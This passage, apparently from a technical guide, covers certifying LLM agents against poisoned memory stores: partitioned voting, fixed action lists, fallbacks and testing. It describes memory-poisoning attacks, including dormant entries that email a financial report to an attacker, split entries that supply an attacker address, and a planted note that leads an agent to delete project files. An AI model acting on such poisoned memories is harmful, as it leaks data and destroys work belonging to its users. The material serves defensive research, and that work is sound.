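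Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved list untrusted memories may occupy, but has not built such a system. If the retrieved lessons vote on the answer, this limit would also bound how many votes an attacker can change, which a certificate needs. For example, a system could fill eight places from vetted teams and two from everyone else, searching the two sets separately. If the vetted lessons are clean, an attacker can change at most two votes. Each changed vote shifts the margin by at most 2, so an observed margin above 4 certifies the answer however many lessons the attacker writes.

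This guarantee depends on the labels being correct. Karunanidhi cites Louck's argument that an attacker can get untrusted text labeled as trusted by having the agent summarize it. Every summary should therefore keep the lowest trust level among its sources.

### Proposing actions from a fixed list

Each isolated call should choose from a short list of actions or abstain. For the failed migration, the options might be to roll back, force the script through or restore last night's backup. The developer has to write this list without using retrieved lessons, because a poisoned lesson could otherwise add an option to it.

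The program should then run a reviewed script for the winning action rather than follow the text of the winning lessons, which could include a harmful command. Details such as the migration's name and the target version should come from the database's own log.

A fixed list of actions also blocks some instructions that lie dormant until a particular task comes up. One example in *MemPoison* tells the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of the end-of-month financial report. No number of votes can select that action if the list does not include emailing an outside address. Across ten undefended models, dormant memories of this type produced the attacker's behavior 76.7% of the time.

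Agents can't immediately use a fix that isn't on the list, but they can propose it for a person to review. Review is slower but suits actions that could destroy data. For low-risk steps, such as choosing which log file to read, free text may be fine without a certificate.

### Setting group size from a pilot

The pilot should use past tasks with a known right action and lessons that a person has reviewed. For each group size, the developer gives the model random groups of relevant lessons and records how often it picks the right action, picks a wrong one or abstains. If there are N relevant lessons in groups of ω, the expected margin between two options is roughly

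(N / ω) × (share right − share wrong)

Here are invented results for a failure with 12 relevant lessons:

| Lessons per group | Groups | Right | Wrong | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 50% | 10% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 80% | 5% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 90% | 5% | 3.4 |

Single lessons give the largest margin here, although one lesson is enough only half the time. Doubling the group size halves the number of votes, so it increases the margin only if the difference between right and wrong more than doubles. If that difference is above 50 points for single lessons, doubling the group size cannot increase the margin.

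A pilot with 100 tasks measures a share near 50% to within about 10 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish 4.8 from 4.5. When the results for two sizes are this close, the smaller size is easier to certify. The developer should also look at results by type of failure, since an average can hide a group of tasks for which single lessons never suffice.

Some lessons are useful only in combination. Suppose six lessons say that rolling back is safe only with a saved checkpoint, six others explain how to check for one, and the model needs one of each kind. Single lessons then produce no useful votes. Random groups of two contain both kinds 54.5% of the time, and groups of three do so 81.8% of the time. Either size yields about 3.3 useful votes on average from the 12 lessons, enough to tolerate one poisoned unit if the system assigns lessons to groups before retrieval. If the store holds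 only one lesson of each kind, at most one group can contain both, and the answer has no protection.

Removing the need for the combination is often better. The agent can query the migration tool to check whether a checkpoint exists and include the result in every prompt. Each lesson of the first kind is then enough by itself, so six of them can produce six votes. This works only if the attacker can't change the tool's output.

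Attackers can split their material too, and *MemPoison* includes attacks made of several harmless-looking entries. For example, one entry mentions two deployment environments, another recommends the newer one for its speed, and a third supplies an address that the attacker controls. A consistency check when entries are written reduced the success rate from 45.4% to 4.8% for single-entry attacks, but only from 51.7% to 22.5% for split attacks. With such defenses in place, split attacks often failed because retrieval did not return all of their entries. When it returned them all, 83.6% of the attacks changed the agent's behavior.

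With one lesson per prompt, the model never reads the attack's three fragments together. The *MemPoison* experiments didn't include this defense, but the counting argument still covers the attack, because the three fragments count as three entries in the attacker's budget. Small groups therefore hinder attacks that need several entries, but they also hinder honest lessons that need each other. Groups of three or more would let a lucky or well-informed attacker get all the fragments into the same prompt, though this would affect only one vote.

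### When no action wins

If no action reaches the required margin, the agent needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the lessons. For the failed migration, it could leave the database locked and call a person. It could also restore a copy of the database and try the rollback there, which would give direct evidence of whether the rollback works.

The developer can set the fallback to favor the less harmful mistake. For example, an agent might force a migration through only when the vote certifies that action, and otherwise leave the database unchanged. An attacker within the budget can then delay a justified forced migration but can't cause an unjustified one. A similar rule for rollbacks makes sense if a rollback would erase new orders.

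Attackers can also trigger the fallback on purpose. Suppose four useful lessons favor A and the developer certifies against t = 2 using the rule a − b > t. Two poisoned lessons for B make the vote 4 to 2. A still leads, but the difference of 2 does not exceed t, so every agent that meets this failure stops. A certificate for the action does not guarantee that the agent will finish its work.

Stopping is usually better than taking a wrong action, but too many stops can make the store useless. In Karunanidhi's test with untrusted evidence, 96.2% of answers were explicit abstentions. Operators should track how often agents fall back for each type of failure. A sudden rise may mean someone is attacking the store, or only that a new software version has made old lessons contradictory.

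### Tasks with many steps

Certifying one decision is much easier than certifying a whole task. If each of 20 steps is certifiable with probability 0.95 and the steps are independent, all 20 are certifiable with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Certifying 80% of such tasks would require a 98.9% certification rate at each step. The agent would fall back once per task on average, since 20 × 0.05 = 1.

Real steps are rarely independent. Up to 95% of tasks could be fully certifiable if the uncertifiable steps cluster in a few difficult tasks, but none would be if every task contained exactly one. A developer should therefore measure the share of fully certifiable tasks rather than calculate it from the share of certifiable steps.

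The figure improves if the agent uses the vote only for steps that are hard to undo. If three of the 20 steps are hard to undo, the agent can certify all three with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. But earlier steps can still affect them. For example, a poisoned lesson might lead the agent to delete the saved checkpoint during a routine cleanup. Rolling back would then really be unsafe, and the certified vote would be correct to reject it, even though the attacker created the situation.

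*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. An unverified note equates routine cleanup with emptying the whole workspace, and an agent turns the note into a lesson. A later agent, told to delete only temporary files, follows the lesson and deletes project files as well. To prevent this, a program can save a snapshot before the uncertified steps and check it before any irreversible action, which should include deleting a snapshot.

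### Controlling what agents write back

When a poisoned lesson misleads agents, the lessons they write can spread its advice to other partitions, because a hash assigns each new lesson at random. After ten such lessons, the 11 entries occupy on average

15 × (1 − (14/15)¹¹) ≈ 8

of 15 partitions. The attacker wrote one entry but could now control a majority of the votes.

A forced migration may finish without an error and still corrupt a table that nobody reads until the end of the month. An agent should therefore record a success in a lesson only after running a check that would detect the damage, such as comparing row counts and constraints before and after the migration.

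Certificates can stop the attacker's influence from spreading to new lessons. If the vote certifies an action, a clean store would have led to the same action, so the attacker did not cause it. A new lesson based on that action and its results carries no influence from the attacker, provided that the program writing the lesson sees only the task and the execution log, not the retrieved lessons or the isolated answers. For a session with several decisions, this holds only if the vote certified every decision that used lessons.

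Lessons from other sessions should wait outside the voting store until a person or a test confirms them. An attacker can use this rule to keep honest lessons out by adding enough poison to push votes below the margin. The rule can therefore slow the store's growth, but it prevents one poisoned entry from multiplying.

If an agent used lessons from only one partition, a simpler rule is to store its new lesson there. This requires a record of sources like the one *MemLineage* keeps. Checking the text can't replace that record, because a summary of poisoned material can look exactly like a summary of honest material.

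An operator can use the same record to clean up afterward. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, the tool Zep Agent Skills links each part of a stored skill to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the tool withdraws the dependent skills from search until they are repaired. A lesson store could do the same when an operator finds a poisoned lesson.

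Pan and colleagues found that changing only the order in which an agent consolidates its experiences can change its later behavior, depending on the program that does the updating. Someone who controls when lessons arrive could therefore influence a merged lesson without writing anything false. Merging lessons only within partitions limits this influence to the votes of the partitions where that person can write.

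Quality scores can also cross partitions. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, describes a system that stores a verifier's reward and confidence with each memory and links memories that conflict. Agents completed more tasks with it than with ReasoningBank, an earlier memory system, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were 2.4 to 3.5 points on terminal and software tasks and larger on web tasks. A partitioned store could use these scores, but a conflict link must not let a lesson in one partition lower the rank of a lesson in another.

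### The nearest tested defense

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the existing defense most like this procedure. The model separately explains how each retrieved memory bears on the task. The system reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations and removes any memory whose chain differs too much from the others. The agent then acts on the remaining memories together.

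Wei and colleagues tested it on a health-records agent against AgentPoison, an attack that plants memories triggered by particular queries. These are the results in percent for the full task:

| Model and retriever | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 | 36.2 | 83.0 | 71.3 |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100 | 36.2 | 62.5 | 63.8 |
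| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 | 12.8 | 76.6 | 75.1 |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100 | 6.4 | 48.9 | 39.2 |

The paper's headline result is a reduction of over 95% in attack success. On this agent, all four setups reach that figure at the retrieval stage, where attack success fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but none reaches it on the complete task. Against query-only injection on general-knowledge questions, the defense reduced attack success from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

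The check worked much better when more memories were retrieved. In one setup, the attack succeeded 42.1% of the time with two memories and 4.3% with eight. This fits the idea that a larger honest majority makes outliers easier to detect. It also suggests that the check would do little for a rare lesson, since a single relevant memory has no others to be compared with.

A-MemGuard also saves rejected reasoning in a second memory, which it consults before later actions to keep agents from repeating mistakes. But if an attacker floods the store until most memories are poisoned, honest reasoning becomes the outlier, and the system may save it as an error to avoid. The second memory would then keep steering agents away from honest reasoning even after someone deletes the poisoned entries.

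These are all measured rates, with no proof of how many poisoned memories the check withstands. The experiments in *MemPoison* and *MemForm* don't provide certified accuracy for agents acting on lessons either. SMSR has a bound, but it covers only malicious answers, and its tests used questions about company policies. A developer who wants to claim certified accuracy for a lesson store therefore has to measure it on that store.

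### Testing the defense

The developer should start by testing the isolation between units, because the proof depends on it and the test takes little effort. A program replaces everything in one unit with hostile text, runs the query again and checks that the prompts sent for all the other units have not changed by a single character. If one has changed, something is carrying information between units, perhaps a shared word count or a deduplication step. The program should repeat this for every unit, both changing old lessons and adding new ones.

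Identical prompts also have to produce identical answers. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran an undefended agent several times at temperature zero, which should remove randomness, but its accuracy still varied by up to 3 points. A developer can store the answer to each exact prompt and reuse it, so a repeated call can't change a vote.

The next thing to measure is how much accuracy the defense loses when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik's study is a good model for this, although it did not test separate answering. It compared four other memory defenses, alone and combined, with an undefended agent. Every condition used the same 255 questions, model, retriever and answer prompt, and ran three times. Comparing results question by question matters because baseline accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 80% across the study's five conversations, a much larger spread than the effect of any defense.

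No defense detectably reduced accuracy, with uncertainty of 2.4 to 4.6 points either way. But one defense, a filter that judges each retrieved memory, withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. In an audit of 50 withheld memories, the content justified only two of the removals. For a voting defense, the equivalent measurements are how often the model abstains on a useful lesson and how often the agent falls back on a clean list, both of which can be high even if accuracy barely changes.

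Bhowmik also corrects an earlier version of the study, which attributed a loss of 4.4 points to the filter. The answers produced with the filter had come from a different model than the baseline answers, and switching models without any defense accounted for 2.9 of those points. A developer who uses a cheaper model for isolated calls should therefore also test that model without the defense.

The four defenses together added only 4.5% to token use, but separate answering will usually add far more. The only evidence of how many tokens A-MemGuard's consensus check uses is indirect. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* reports that its own defense used up to 37.7% fewer tokens than A-MemGuard and ran up to 2.13 times as fast.

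The developer can then compute certified accuracy for each budget on tasks not used in the pilot. With 200 tasks, a result of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. The developer should also break down the results by the number of useful lessons for each task, because a store can look well protected if most test tasks concern common failures. For long tasks, the developer should report both the share of certified steps and the share of tasks in which every lesson-based decision is certified.

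Attacks come after this, mainly to find mistakes in the program. Four are particularly relevant to a lesson store:

- One contributor floods the store with similar lessons.
- Several entries are harmless separately but recommend a harmful action when read together.
- A genuine lesson about one database version appears to apply to all versions.
- A lesson gives the right advice and adds an extra command.

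If an attack within the budget changes a certified action, either the program or the proof has an error. The test should then continue for several rounds in which agents write new lessons, and the developer should count the partitions that contain anything derived from the original poison.

The developer can test whether a particular lesson causes harm by using matched replay, the method in *ExpGuard*. The agent runs twice from the same saved state, once with the original lesson and once with a version whose advice has been neutralized. Everything else stays the same. Each run receives one score for attack success and another for completing the legitimate task. If a run crashes or its result is unclear, the outcome counts as unknown, not safe. Repeating each pair helps separate the lesson's effect from random variation.

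The choice of test tasks affects what an attack success rate means. Pan and colleagues count only queries that the agent handles correctly both without memory and with a clean memory. This isolates the damage done by poisoned memories but leaves out every task that requires a lesson. A lesson store exists for those tasks, so an evaluation should report them separately, including how often the agent takes the right action under attack.
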